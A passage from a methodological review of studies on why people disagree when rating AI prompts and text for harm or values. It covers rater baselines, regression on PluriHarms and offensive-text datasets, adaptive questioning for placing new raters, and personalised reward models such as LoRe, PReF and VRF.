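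Leaving out the item baselines causes the same mistake with item features. The standard error of a feature's effect should be √(400/150), or 1.6 points, but the model estimates it at about 0.18. In a sparse design, the omission can also make raters who happened to receive worse items seem stricter than they are.

Maurer and colleagues tested the effect of rater baselines on POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 people rated Reddit comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. With a baseline for each comment but not for each rater, Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher than the comparison group, with a standard error of 0.04. Adding a baseline for each rater barely changed the estimate, to 0.19, but raised the standard error to 0.16 and the p-value from 0.00004 to 0.24. All the other significant differences between demographic groups also became non-significant. The new interval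 for Black raters runs from 0.13 points lower to 0.50 points higher, so 262 people are too few to tell whether the groups rate differently.

A model that gives each rater only a personal baseline can still overstate the certainty of interactions between rater traits and request features. Someone may react strongly to sexual content for reasons unrelated to respect for authority, so 20 ratings of sexual requests by that person are not 20 separate pieces of evidence about authority. Adding a random slope addresses this by giving each rater a personal sensitivity to the feature. Maurer and colleagues left random slopes out because their models, with hundreds of features, would have been infeasible to compute, so their interactions may look more certain than they are.

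### PluriHarms: 100 raters and 150 prompts

PluriHarms is well suited to this kind of regression because all 100 raters judged all 150 prompts. Before rating, they answered 60 questions, which included the two value instruments already described, 16 questions on empathy, four on intellect and imagination, and eight on familiarity with AI. Li and colleagues turned the answers into 21 scores and reduced these to the three factors mentioned earlier. Factor 1 contrasts power and authority with universalism and benevolence. Factor 2 combines empathy, concern about harm and fairness, imagination and knowledge of AI. Factor 3 contrasts tradition, authority and purity with hedonism and stimulation.

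With ten demographic and background variables, such as age, education and experience of abuse online, this made 13 traits. Language models supplied the features of the prompts, including the types of harmful action, the likely effects and the values at stake. The main results, all as shares of the total variance in the ratings, were:

| Predictors | Baselines in the model | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | Prompts only | 0.023 |
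| Traits and products of two traits | Prompts only | 0.069 |
| Prompt features | Raters only | 0.273 |
| Traits, prompt features and products of the two | None | 0.300 |

Ten of the 13 traits were significant. Raters gave higher harm scores if they had seen more abuse online or used social media more often. Raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower scores. Li and colleagues defend the small R² of 0.023 by pointing out that most variation lies between prompts, where traits can't explain it. They are right that R² counts this variation in its denominator. Since everyone rated the same prompts, a trait's main effect can explain only differences in how strict raters are overall.

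However, by the same reasoning, the result may be due to chance. Thirteen traits with no connection to harm would explain, on average, 13/99, or 13%, of the differences in strictness among 100 people. If strictness made up 15% of the total variance, for instance, that would give an R² of 0.020, close to the published figure. The significance tests can't rule out chance because the model has no rater baselines. Li and colleagues also argue that the traits improved the model's BIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra predictors, but the models they compared this way had no rater baselines either, so the BIC is calculated as if 15,000 independent ratings had confirmed an accidental difference between people.

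The R² of 0.069 is even weaker evidence. A product of two traits, such as education and Factor 2, is also a fixed property of a rater, so it can explain only strictness. Thirteen traits and their 78 pairs give 91 possible predictors for 100 people. Used together, 91 random predictors would explain about 92% of the differences in strictness. An automatic procedure chose 24 predictors, and it could have found a good fit in noise. Political differences may be larger among people with more experience of online abuse, but that finding needs to be tested on a new sample.

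The prompt features have the opposite problem, because they were tested with rater baselines but no prompt baselines. The procedure kept 42 features for 150 prompts, and 42 random features would explain about 28% of the differences between prompts. Still, the direction of the strongest effects makes sense. Raters gave higher scores to prompts involving harm to children, self-harm and crime, and lower scores to those involving psychological or social harm.

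Patterned disagreement appears only in the products of traits and prompt features, and Li and colleagues report 21 significant products. Raters high on Factor 1 reacted more strongly to sexual content and less strongly to harm to children. Race had no significant main effect but appeared in six of the 21 products. White raters reacted more strongly to prompts about crime and self-harm and less strongly to sexual content. As with the invented questionnaire, a trait that seems irrelevant on average may matter for particular items.

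These effects are small. The largest is 0.036 standard deviations, or about one point on the 100-point scale if the ratings have a standard deviation of around 30. When every rater rates every prompt, the shares for traits and prompt features add up, here to 0.273 + 0.023 = 0.296, so the products raised R² by about 0.004. Summing the squares of the 21 coefficients gives another low estimate, roughly 0.013. Some of the 21 effects may be due to chance, because the model had no random slopes. On this evidence, the traits explained about 1% of the total variance through patterned disagreement. The share of the stable pattern this represents is unknown because nobody rated a prompt twice.

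### Predicting PluriHarms ratings from other ratings

Li and colleagues also tested how well AI models could predict each person's ratings of 50 prompts after seeing ratings of the other 100. The table gives the average error of GPT-4.1, converted to the 100-point scale:

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average error |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 26.3 |
| The panel's average ratings | 25.4 |
| A written summary of the person's values, inferred from their ratings | 23.3 |
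| The person's own ratings | 19.6 |

Using the person's own ratings instead of the averages reduced the error by almost a quarter. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that people weigh kinds of harm differently. But a person's ratings also show how strict that person is and how widely they spread their answers. A useful comparison would have been the panel's average for each prompt, adjusted for the person's strictness and spread.

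A smaller test gives better evidence of patterned disagreement. When the model was given only 10 or 20 of a rater's ratings, it predicted better if the rated prompts resembled the one it had to predict. Choosing similar prompts didn't consistently help when the ratings were panel averages. This would be expected if raters have their own reactions to particular topics. None of these predictions used the questionnaires, so the test doesn't show whether raters' stated values would have improved them.

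### Four datasets with both baselines

Maurer and colleagues modelled four English-language datasets on offensive or hateful text, with baselines for both raters and items. The predictors were rater characteristics, features of the wording, and products of these, which gave between 455 and 1,652 effects per dataset. To avoid mistaking chance patterns for real effects, they used a statistical prior that pulls small or uncertain effects towards zero. They counted an effect as surviving if its 90% interval still excluded zero.

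| Dataset | Raters | Characteristics that survived on their own | Example of a surviving interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | 262 | None | Age and number of hateful words |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1,385 | None | Political ideology and age |
| D3CODE | 4,309, in two halves | Care, in both halves | Gender and words about prostitution |
| CTDP | 10,958, of which three subsets analysed | Two opinions about the comment, in all three subsets | Having been a target of abuse and views on technology |

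In POPQUORN, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. In the hate speech data, scores fell with age among conservatives and rose with age among liberals. One surviving interaction was an accident of sampling, because Hindu raters happened to receive more of the comments containing slang, misspellings and foreign scripts, and tended to rate those comments as not hateful.

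Sachdeva and colleagues found, in the same hate speech dataset, that most groups gave higher hate scores to comments about their own group. This is an interaction between the rater's race and the comment's target. Maurer and colleagues' item features describe a comment's wording and do not directly record whom it targets, so their null result for race alone is compatible with Sachdeva and colleagues' finding.

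Care, from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, was the only general value linked to ratings in both halves of D3CODE. Each half had over 2,000 raters, about eight times as many as POPQUORN, so it could reveal effects that POPQUORN was too small to detect. D3CODE has no calibration questions, so part of the link may reflect raters using the scales in the questionnaire and the rating task in similar ways. The prior can also favour one of several correlated scores, so the other foundations may still matter.

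The two characteristics that remained in CTDP, a set of social media comments rated for toxicity, were whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These are hardly traits. Someone who wants a comment removed will usually call it toxic, so these answers predict the ratings but don't explain them.

Maurer and colleagues don't report R² for any of the models, so their results don't show how much of the disagreement the characteristics explain together. They show only which effects are statistically significant under strict criteria. About half of the effects that met these criteria in D3CODE appeared in both halves of the raters, although the halves had similar demographics and judged the same comments. A researcher with data from only one half could not have known which effects would recur.

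### Seeing one's own values in a post

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,079 Americans how strongly posts from X expressed each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values. Each person rated 30 posts, and a typical post had six raters. Raters disagreed about what a post expressed, rather than whether it was good or harmful. A rater who disliked tradition could still recognise a post as expressing it.

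Agreement was low even after training, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 between two people's ratings of the same post. This measure understates agreement when a post expresses few values. If two raters each see only one value in a post, and they see different ones, their correlation is about −0.06, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent.

For 8 of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in posts. These were dominance, resources, achievement, stimulation, personal security, societal security, and self-direction in thought and in action. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. Chance would produce only about one significant result in 19 tests, and a general tendency to give high ratings should have affected all 19 values. But the main text doesn't mention a baseline for each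 rater, and without one, some of the eight links could be accidental. The number of significant links also doesn't show how strong they are.

Raters disagreed most about humility, caring and dependability, and none of these was among the eight. If nearly everyone considers caring important, questionnaire answers vary too little to explain much about who sees it in a post. Raters may also disagree about what the word means. One participant thought a post about a solar storm showed care because it shared useful information, while another focused on the beauty of the northern lights.

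Raters' answers about actual posts helped predict their ratings. A language model trained on the raters' consensus had an average correlation of 0.29 with individual raters. A second model that also used each person's answers to 25 questions about what particular posts expressed raised this to 0.33. These questions were close to the rating task, unlike questions about a person's own values.

### Demographics, attitudes and individuals

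These studies are weak evidence that attitudes explain more than demographics, because they rarely compared the two fairly. In D3CODE, care is a single score estimated from every rater, while country divides the raters into 21 groups. In PluriHarms, the background variables with the largest effects included experience of online abuse and political affiliation, which are neither fixed demographic facts nor answers to a value questionnaire. Maurer and colleagues note that using demographics to predict individual labels improved predictions in some studies but not in others.

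A question's closeness to the rating task seems to matter more than its category. Age is only distantly related to a judgement of a particular comment, how much a rater values care is more closely related, and an opinion about removing that comment is almost the same judgement. Attitudes to the general topic, such as free speech, are probably the best compromise between predicting ratings and explaining them.

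Even a real difference between groups is a poor guide to any one member. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a pattern among groups also holds among individuals. The sociologist William Robinson showed in 1950 that the two patterns can be opposite. American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

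A milder form of the mistake is more common in research on raters. Suppose one group's average harm score is 52 and another's is 48, and individuals within each group have a standard deviation of 10. With thousands of raters, the difference would be highly significant. But a randomly chosen rater from the higher-scoring group would be stricter than a randomly chosen rater from the other group only 61% of the time. Group membership explains about 4% of the variance in strictness. Knowing a rater's group would reduce the typical error of a guess at that rater's score from 10.2 points to 10.

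The group difference may still matter to a developer deciding whom to recruit, because a panel drawn entirely from one group would give averages that are four points off for the other. But the difference is not a good reason to estimate an absent rater's ratings from their age or race.

### Is the disagreement social?

In *Social or Individual Disagreement?*, Chulvi, Fontanella and colleagues argue that disagreement among raters comes from conflicting social positions, not individual differences. They had 76 Spanish psychology students decide whether each of 210 jokes was sexist. Other annotators had already judged all the jokes to be prejudiced against women, and 81% of the students' labels agreed.

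Chulvi and colleagues mainly argue that if disagreement were individual, adding raters should keep increasing it. They drew random samples of 3 to 45 students, 10,000 times for each size, and found that agreement stabilised at about 12. But the average agreement between two randomly chosen students should be the same whether the sample has 3 people or 45. Only its margin of error shrinks as the sample grows, and they located the figure of 12 by looking for a bend in the curve of that margin's width. Students who labelled the jokes by flipping coins would produce a similar curve, so the test can't distinguish social disagreement from any other kind.

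The students also answered six questions measuring hostility to feminism, for example whether women are easily offended. Their scores correlated at 0.23 with their reluctance to call jokes sexist and explained 5.5% of its variance. With 76 people, the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.01 to 0.44. This R² is more than twice the PluriHarms figure for traits, but Chulvi and colleagues divided by differences in strictness alone. The PluriHarms figure would be larger if Li and colleagues had done the same.

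If shared attitudes produced shared judgements, students with similar attitudes should agree with each other more. The 12 with the least hostility did, with an agreement coefficient of 0.78 compared with 0.63 for all students, but the 12 with the most hostility did not, at 0.60. Chulvi and colleagues interpret low agreement as a sign of a social position that is still forming. A simpler explanation for the difference is that the students with the least hostility called nearly every joke sexist. Two people who each apply a label to 95% of the items must agree on at least 90% of them, whatever their reasons.

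The contrast between social and individual factors is also less sharp than the title suggests. Hostility to feminism, for example, is an individual trait that a questionnaire can measure, but it may come from family, friends and politics. Researchers can test how much of the stable disagreement lies between social groups and how much lies within them. The D3CODE comparison of individuals with countries doesn't cover smaller groups, such as political movements.

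### Why the studies disagree

Missing rater baselines explain much of the contrast between PluriHarms, where most traits were significant, and the two datasets in which no characteristic remained significant on its own. The number of tests also matters. In *Capturing Human Perspectives in NLP*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Kanclerz and colleagues compared 40 raters' scores on questionnaires about personality, humour, health, stress and emotion with their ratings of Polish internet comments on 26 scales, such as joy and offensiveness. The questionnaires give about 25 scores, so there are some 650 possible correlations, of which around 32 would be significant by chance. The researchers report that agreeable and conscientious people differed from others mainly in their ratings of positive emotions, a result that needs checking on new raters.

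They found surprisingly weak correlations (−0.02 to 0.13) between people's scores for four styles of humour and how funny those people found the texts. A questionnaire about making jokes may be a poor measure of what someone finds funny. Weak measures also limit PluriHarms, which used only one question for each Schwartz value and then reduced 21 scores to three factors.

The choice of items affects how raters disagree and which differences between them can explain it. The jokes in the Spanish study all expressed prejudice against women, so the study could show that some raters were stricter than others but had little chance of finding people who object to one kind of prejudice and tolerate another. Texts also differ in how much disagreement they cause. *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) used features such as length, emotion and irony to predict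 how much annotators would disagree about which morals or values a text expressed. The features explained 2.9%, 9.7% and 18.0% of the variance in three datasets. These are percentages of the variation between texts in the amount of disagreement, so they can't be compared with those for questionnaires. Falk and Lapesa had no information about the annotators, so they couldn't test who disagreed with whom.

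A direct test would be to predict the ratings of people whose data weren't used to fit the model. Li and colleagues held back prompts but not people. A researcher could instead fit the model to 90 of the 100 PluriHarms raters, predict the strictness and factor scores of the other ten from their questionnaires, and repeat this until every rater has been left out once. The factors would have to be derived from the 90 raters each time, so that the other ten don't influence how the factors are defined. Traits that correlated with the scores of the 90 only by chance would fail to predict the scores of the other ten. With 100 raters, the correlation between predicted and actual scores would have a standard error of about 0.10, small enough to detect a questionnaire that explains 10% of the differences but not one that explains 1%.

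## Placing a new rater with a few questions

When someone joins after the panel has finished, researchers can keep the item averages and loadings from the original panel, ask the newcomer to judge a few items, and estimate only that person's strictness and factor score, without refitting the whole model.

Suppose a fifth rater joins the invented table and gives item A 60 and item B 80. The panel averaged 70 for both items, and the loadings are +10 for A and −10 for B. With b for strictness and f for the factor score, the two answers give

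$$60 = 70 + b + 10f \qquad\qquad 80 = 70 + b - 10f$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 20f = −20, so the factor score is −1, the same as for raters 2 and 4. Adding the equations gives a strictness of 0, so the fifth rater is as strict as the average panel member. The panel averaged 30 for both C and D, whose loadings are also +10 and −10. The model therefore predicts that the fifth rater will give C 30 − 10 = 20 and D 30 + 10 = 40.

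A and C would have been a poor choice of questions because both load +10. If the fifth rater had given them 60 and 20, both answers would be 10 points below the panel's average, and a factor score of −1 or a strictness of −10 would explain them equally well. But the predicted score for B would be 80 under the first explanation and 60 under the second.

### When one answer is off by 10 points

If momentary noise had led the fifth rater to give A 70 instead of 60, the factor score would be −0.5 and the strictness 5. C has the same loading as A, so its prediction would rise by the same 10 points, from 20 to 30, while the prediction for D would stay at 40. The researcher couldn't detect the error from the fit, because two unknowns can always be chosen to fit two answers perfectly.

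The usual protection is to combine the answers with what is already known from the panel about people in general. Suppose factor scores have a standard deviation of 1 across raters, while strictness and the error in a single answer each have a standard deviation of 10. Bayes' rule then gives the fifth rater a score of −0.67 instead of −1, with a standard error of 0.58. The mistaken answer changes that score to −0.33, a shift of 0.33 instead of 0.5, but the method also pulls every newcomer's score towards the average.

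Asking more questions reduces both problems, but real factors are weaker than the one in the table. In the larger panel, patterned disagreement and noise had a combined variance of 100, and one factor might account for 30 of that. If a newcomer answers n items with loadings of equal size, half positive and half negative, the reliability of their score is 30n / (30n + 70), which is 0.46 with two items, 0.81 with ten and 0.90 with about twenty.

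### What makes a question informative

A question is informative when it splits people along a factor. Suppose a new rater is equally likely to belong to either of two camps. That uncertainty amounts to one bit, so a question whose answer always revealed the rater's camp would provide one bit of information.

| Request | Camp 1 calls it harmful | Camp 2 calls it harmful | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
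| Nearly everyone condemns it | 98% | 90% | 0.02 bits |
| It is too vague to judge | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| The camps disagree about it | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

The vague request divides people as evenly as the last one, but a person's answer doesn't show which group they belong to. Disagreement is still a useful first filter for choosing questions. *Controversy and Conformity* (Kanclerz, 2021) found that a few labels from a person on the most controversial texts were enough to improve predictions of what that person would find aggressive.

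### Choosing the next question

The best next question depends on the answers so far. Montgomery and Rossiter (2020), in *So many questions, so little time*, give the example of a political knowledge test. Someone who has just correctly defined the Byrd Rule, an obscure US Senate rule, almost certainly knows what office Mike Pence holds, so asking would waste time.

Computerized adaptive testing, a method from educational testing, automates this reasoning. The researcher first needs a calibration sample to estimate how each question relates to the factor. For each new rater, the software starts from the distribution of scores in that sample. It then presents the most informative question, updates its estimate of the rater's score, and repeats these two steps until it meets a stopping rule.

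One measure of how informative a question will be is Fisher information. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$I(f) = d^2\,p\,(1 - p)$$

where d is the question's discrimination, or how sharply answers change with the factor, and p is the probability that a person with score f says yes. A question with a discrimination of 2 is worth 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 for someone who might answer either way. For someone with a 95% chance of saying yes, it is worth only 0.19, less than the 0.25 from a question half as sharp that the person might answer either way. The standard error of the score is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so ten questions worth 1 each bring it to 0.32.

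Fisher information depends on the current estimate of the person's score, which may be far off after one or two answers. Expected information gain takes the uncertainty into account:

$$\text{gain}(q) = H(f) - \sum_k P(k)\,H(f \mid k)$$

H is the uncertainty about the person's score, measured in bits, and k stands for each possible answer to question q. The software calculates how much uncertainty would remain after each answer and weights each result by how likely that answer is. Montgomery and Rossiter use the same method but measure uncertainty as variance. A researcher who cares about particular items can instead choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about the answers to those items. For example, if the task contains only requests about drugs, the researcher doesn't need to measure someone's position on privacy.

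After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each possible score by the probability that a person with that score would give that answer. If the newcomer calls the last request in the table harmful, the probability that they belong to camp 1 rises from 50% to 90%. A similar answer to another request of the same kind would raise it to 99%, and the opposite answer would return it to 50%.

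### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of questions. Another is to stop when the standard error falls below a threshold, so that everyone's score is about equally precise. *Development of a Computerized Adaptive Test for Problematic Mobile Phone Use* shows what this costs, using the recorded answers of 885 people:

| Standard error at which the test stops | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
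|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 4.1 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Reliability | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Reducing the standard error from 0.4 to 0.3 takes twice as many questions. For some people the test may never reach the threshold, because it has too few questions suited to them. *Reducing patient burden of PROMs in healthcare through advanced computerized adaptive testing* (Luijten, Schalet and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in Dutch children's answers about anxiety and depression. The test stopped at a standard error of 0.32 or after 12 questions. Children who reported no symptoms had to answer all 12, because most questions were about degrees of distress.

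Luijten and colleagues added a third rule, which stops the test when another question would barely reduce the standard error. With a minimum reduction of 0.01, the children without symptoms answered seven questions about anxiety and five about depression. But their scores shifted by more than 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, and a difference of 2 or 3 points can matter clinically. The average shift across all the children does not show this.

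### Adaptive and fixed questions compared

Montgomery and Rossiter tested adaptive questions on people recruited online. They first gave five full personality questionnaires to 1,204 people to calibrate the method. They then randomly assigned 1,335 others to answer either a fixed short form of two to five questions or the same number of adaptive questions. Both groups also answered the rest of the questionnaire, so their short scores could be compared with their full scores.

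Adaptive questions gave more accurate scores than the fixed form on all five questionnaires, by the main measure of error. Their advantage ranged from 0.2 to 13.3 percentage points, relative to the error from randomly chosen questions. On the questionnaire with the smallest advantage, the fixed form was more accurate by a second measure of error. The benefit of adaptive questions was clearest for right-wing authoritarianism, where the fixed form measured people at the low end badly. The fixed form also made authoritarianism seem more strongly related to other political attitudes than it was, which would matter in a study of why raters disagree.

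In adaptive testing, a careless first answer can lead to badly chosen questions later. Montgomery and Rossiter suggest starting with less discriminating questions and saving the most discriminating ones until the estimate is more secure.

A wrong model of how people answer can also lead to poorly chosen questions. Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, represented people with 2,058 AI personas, each based on a real American's answers to more than 500 questions. The language model GPT-5-mini estimated how likely each persona was to choose each answer to a new question, so a researcher can add a question without first collecting anyone's answers to it. When a newcomer answers, Bayes' rule gives more weight to the personas that were likely to answer the same way.

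With simulated people generated from the personas, adaptive questions gave the best predictions until nearly all the questions had been used. Wang and colleagues then ran the test on answers from 17,692 real people to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The software could ask up to 86 questions and had to predict the answers to five others. The table gives the log loss, which is lower when the method assigned a higher probability to the answer the person gave. Assigning equal probability to each of the four options would score 1.386.

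| Questions asked | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, adaptive questions | 1.019 | 1.006 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Personas, fixed questions chosen in advance | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.988 |
| Personas, random questions | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.015 | 1.010 | 1.000 |
| Best standard adaptive test | 1.044 | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.015 | 1.011 |

Adaptive questions did best when raters answered 5 or 10 questions, and the fixed set did best from 15 to 50. Wang and colleagues explain that the adaptive method can settle too early on the wrong personas and then choose questions that refine that wrong guess. A fixed set covers a wider range. Everyone had the same five target questions, so the crossover might come at a different number of questions with other targets. The differences are also small. With 20 questions, the typical probability assigned to the right answer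 was about 37.6% with the fixed set and 36.8% with adaptive questions.

Even with randomly chosen questions, the personas also beat the best of the four standard adaptive tests at every number of questions tested. Modelling the links between answers well seems to matter more than choosing the questions well.

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, reached a similar result with simulated users. The users' preferences were about how an AI answer is written, such as its tone and level of detail, so they were not value judgements. The method, CAPE, learns from complete profiles which preferences go together. If a user rejects a conversational tone, for example, CAPE may next ask about formal definitions.

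After five questions, CAPE achieved on average 80.8% of the improvement that full knowledge of the user would have brought. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions achieved 68.5%. But a baseline that asked nothing and assumed average preferences achieved 72% to 82%, depending on the subject, and beat the trained model on three of the four subjects. CAPE's five questions added only 4 to 6 points to this baseline. Choosing the questions adaptively saved about one question compared with choosing them at random. Without the learned links between preferences, CAPE performed close to the baseline. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users would be less consistent.

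### VISTA and the World Values Survey

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for short questionnaires that summarises a person's answers as 32 numbers and estimates the uncertainty of each. The system chooses the question expected to reveal most about the answers it has to predict. It stops when the expected information from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of that from the first. A second network then uses the 32 numbers to adjust a language model so that it answers as the person would.

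Xu and colleagues tested the system on 848 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who had already completed the World Values Survey. They revealed each person's recorded answers one at a time, from a pool of 131 questions, and had the system predict the person's answers to eight other questions. The system stopped after 8.1 questions on average, with 93.5% of the gain in accuracy that the full questionnaire would have brought. A single question gave 43.5% of that gain. A standard adaptive test stopped after 6.7 questions with 31.2% of the gain, and reached 42.2% with the best of five stopping thresholds.

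The standard test was a weak baseline for this task because it places people on one dimension, while the survey covers 15 topics, including religion, economics and trust in institutions. The comparison therefore shows that one dimension is too few, but not how much of VISTA's advantage comes from choosing better questions. A test with several dimensions, like some that Wang and colleagues used, would have been a fairer comparison.

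The full questionnaire also improved accuracy only slightly. VISTA's lead of 51 percentage points over the best standard threshold amounted to 1.65 points of accuracy, which implies a full gain of about 3 points. The language model is partly responsible. In a separate test with about 130 answers per person, the adjusted language model predicted 64.9% of the remaining answers, compared with 63.3% when given an average profile. Predictions made directly from the profile's 32 numbers, without the language model, were right 78.9% of the time, compared with 72.7% for an average profile. On contested questions, the direct method gained more, rising from 58.7% to 71.1%. Researchers who want to predict a rater's answers should therefore work directly from the profile.

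VISTA did less well on PrimeX, a set of 858 Americans' answers about their opinions and their general beliefs about the world. Xu and colleagues reused the part of the system that summarises answers, which they had trained on the World Values Survey. VISTA stopped after about a quarter of the 33 available questions and achieved 62.5% of the full gain. The standard test never reached its threshold for precision, so it used nearly all of its ten questions and achieved 58.3%. The difference between the two results could easily be due to chance.

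Both tests used survey answers to predict other survey answers. People's answering habits may have made the predictions more accurate, because Xu and colleagues split each rating scale at its midpoint, and someone who tends to choose high numbers would often be above it. The paper cites research showing that values are only modestly related to behaviour, and leaves open whether such a profile would predict judgements about concrete dilemmas. Judging a request to an AI is closer to judging a dilemma than to rating the importance of religion.

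### Value questions or anchor items

A new rater can answer abstract value questions or judge anchor items from the task. Anchor items are much more efficient for placing the rater on a factor in that task. In the earlier example, a care score with a reliability of 0.6 had a true correlation of 0.40 with a factor. It would explain 0.40² × 0.6, or about 10%, of the real differences between raters on that factor, while two well-chosen anchor items would explain 46%. Anchor items also take less extra work, because each answer is itself a usable rating and the loadings are already available from the panel.

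Value questions are probably easier to fake than anchor items. An applicant for a rating job can guess that an employer wants to hear that fairness is important, but would find it harder to guess which score for a borderline request will look best. Researchers can also mix anchor items into ordinary work, where raters won't notice them. Anchor items would become easier to fake if raters shared them or learned the panel's averages. Adaptive selection would help a little, because different raters would see different items.

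Value questions have the advantage of not being tied to one task. A rater's score on a factor in harm ratings may be useless for predicting their judgements of political bias, and finding out would require a new panel. But the evidence for transfer from abstract questions is modest. Xu and colleagues used 18 questions about general beliefs, such as whether everything happens for a reason, to predict opinions about medicine, science and risk. The direct method's predictions were correct 63.2% of the time when they used a person's own answers and 61.2% when they used somebody else's.

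A sensible compromise is to place new raters with about ten anchor items, chosen in advance to cover every factor, and to add adaptive items if the scores are still too uncertain. A value questionnaire is worth adding if the researcher wants to explain the placement or expects to use the same raters on other tasks.

### Unusual raters

Scores based on few answers lie too close to the average, so the estimate for a rater whose true score is +2 would average only 0.92 with two anchor items and 1.62 with ten. When everyone answers the same questions, this shrinkage affects everyone in the same proportion. But an adaptive test can stop sooner for some people, so two raters with the same views can get different scores. This probably explains the shifts among the children without symptoms, since the method starts everyone at the average.

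*LASSO-Based Pattern Recognition for Replenished Items With Graded Responses* cites research showing that, for people far from the level the questions suit best, stopping after a fixed number of questions makes the test less accurate, while stopping at a set standard error can make it very long.

In VISTA's results on PrimeX, 38% of the answers differed from the majority's, and the adjusted language model predicted only 24.4% of these correctly. Each question had two options, so for most of these answers the model predicted the majority view. Compared with using an average profile, knowing the person raised accuracy on these answers by 11.2 points but lowered accuracy on majority answers by 3.7 points. Overall accuracy hides how poorly the model predicts answers that differ from the majority's, because most answers are majority answers.

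More questions cannot help if a rater's views don't fit any existing factor. Suppose a sixth rater gives the four items in the table 80, 80, 20 and 20. The model would treat this rater as average, with a strictness of 0 and a factor score of 0. It would predict 70, 70, 30 and 30, so every prediction would be off by 10 points. The rater may tend to spread answers widely, or may be making a distinction that nobody on the original panel made. Similarly, Wang and colleagues warn that if the personas under-represent a group, the method will give too little probability to its members' views and predict their answers badly.

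Researchers can look for such raters by comparing predicted and actual answers on a few extra anchor items. Xu and colleagues propose a related check that measures how well a person's answers fit the patterns in the population, so that the system can ask more questions of people who fit poorly. Reporting a standard error with every score also helps. A score of 0 with a standard error of 0.9 means the researcher knows almost nothing about the rater, while a score of 0 with a standard error of 0.3 is evidence of a position near the middle.

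## Predicting one rater's judgements with a personal reward model

A factor model can predict how a new rater would judge items that the panel has already rated, but not items nobody has rated, because those have no loadings. This is a problem for AI developers, since language models write new answers all the time. Personal reward models avoid this problem by calculating an item's loadings from its text. However, there is little evidence that, on real conversations, they predict a person's choices better than a single model for everyone.

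### A reward as a weighted sum

For rater r and item i, here a prompt together with an answer, the reward is

$$R_{ri} = w_{r1}\phi_1(i) + w_{r2}\phi_2(i) + \dots + w_{rK}\phi_K(i)$$

Each φ is a basis reward, a score for the item that is the same for every rater. Each w is the weight rater r gives it. The weights correspond to rater scores in a factor model, and the basis rewards to item loadings.

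Most of the data consist of choices between two answers. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that rater r prefers answer i to answer j:

$$P_r(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_{ri} - R_{rj})}}$$

Suppose one basis reward measures directness and another measures caution. Answer 1 scores 2 for directness and 0 for caution, while answer 2 scores 1 for directness and 3 for caution. For a rater whose weights are 0.9 for directness and 0.1 for caution, the rewards are 1.8 and 1.2, which gives a 65% probability that the rater prefers answer 1. For a rater whose weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the rewards are 0.4 and 2.6, and the probability of preferring answer 1 is 10%.

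*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) derives its basis rewards from an existing reward model, which turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers representing the text. LoRe learns a table of coefficients that converts an embedding into K basis rewards. Because any text has an embedding, LoRe can score an answer that nobody has rated. For a new rater, it keeps the coefficients fixed and estimates only the K weights, just as a researcher places a newcomer on existing factors.

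### LoRe, PReF and variational reward factorization

LoRe requires each rater's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. A basis reward for directness can therefore count more for some raters than for others, but LoRe can represent a rater who dislikes directness only if another basis reward favours its opposite.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, a method that allows negative weights. Training from random starting values gave unstable results, so PReF starts from a singular value decomposition of the table of choices and penalises large weights. It also shows each new rater the pairs of answers whose outcome is most uncertain. With 15 such pairs, it predicted preferences as well as with more than 40 random pairs.

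The decomposition needs several people to judge the same pairs, which PRISM's raters did not do, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate raters until each prompt had 50 preferences. PReF's results on PRISM therefore largely describe these simulated raters.

A small study also tested PReF with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices, which PReF used to estimate their weights. They then made 15 more choices between a default GPT-4o answer and a version tailored to their weights, and preferred the tailored version 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). The basis rewards came from simulated people with traits such as a liking for long answers, so the study was about style more than values. It also didn't include answers tailored to a different volunteer. If most of the volunteers liked longer answers, a version written for any of them might have beaten the default.

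*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) deals with raters who have little data. Its method, VRF, represents a rater as a range of possible positions instead of a single point. VRF estimates a position from each past choice and combines the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. The basis rewards also have positions, and VRF gives most weight to those near the rater.

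VRF also makes cautious predictions when the basis rewards disagree about a pair of answers. If m is the weighted average of the differences between the two answers, and v is the weighted variance of those differences, the probability becomes

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-m / \sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}\right)}$$

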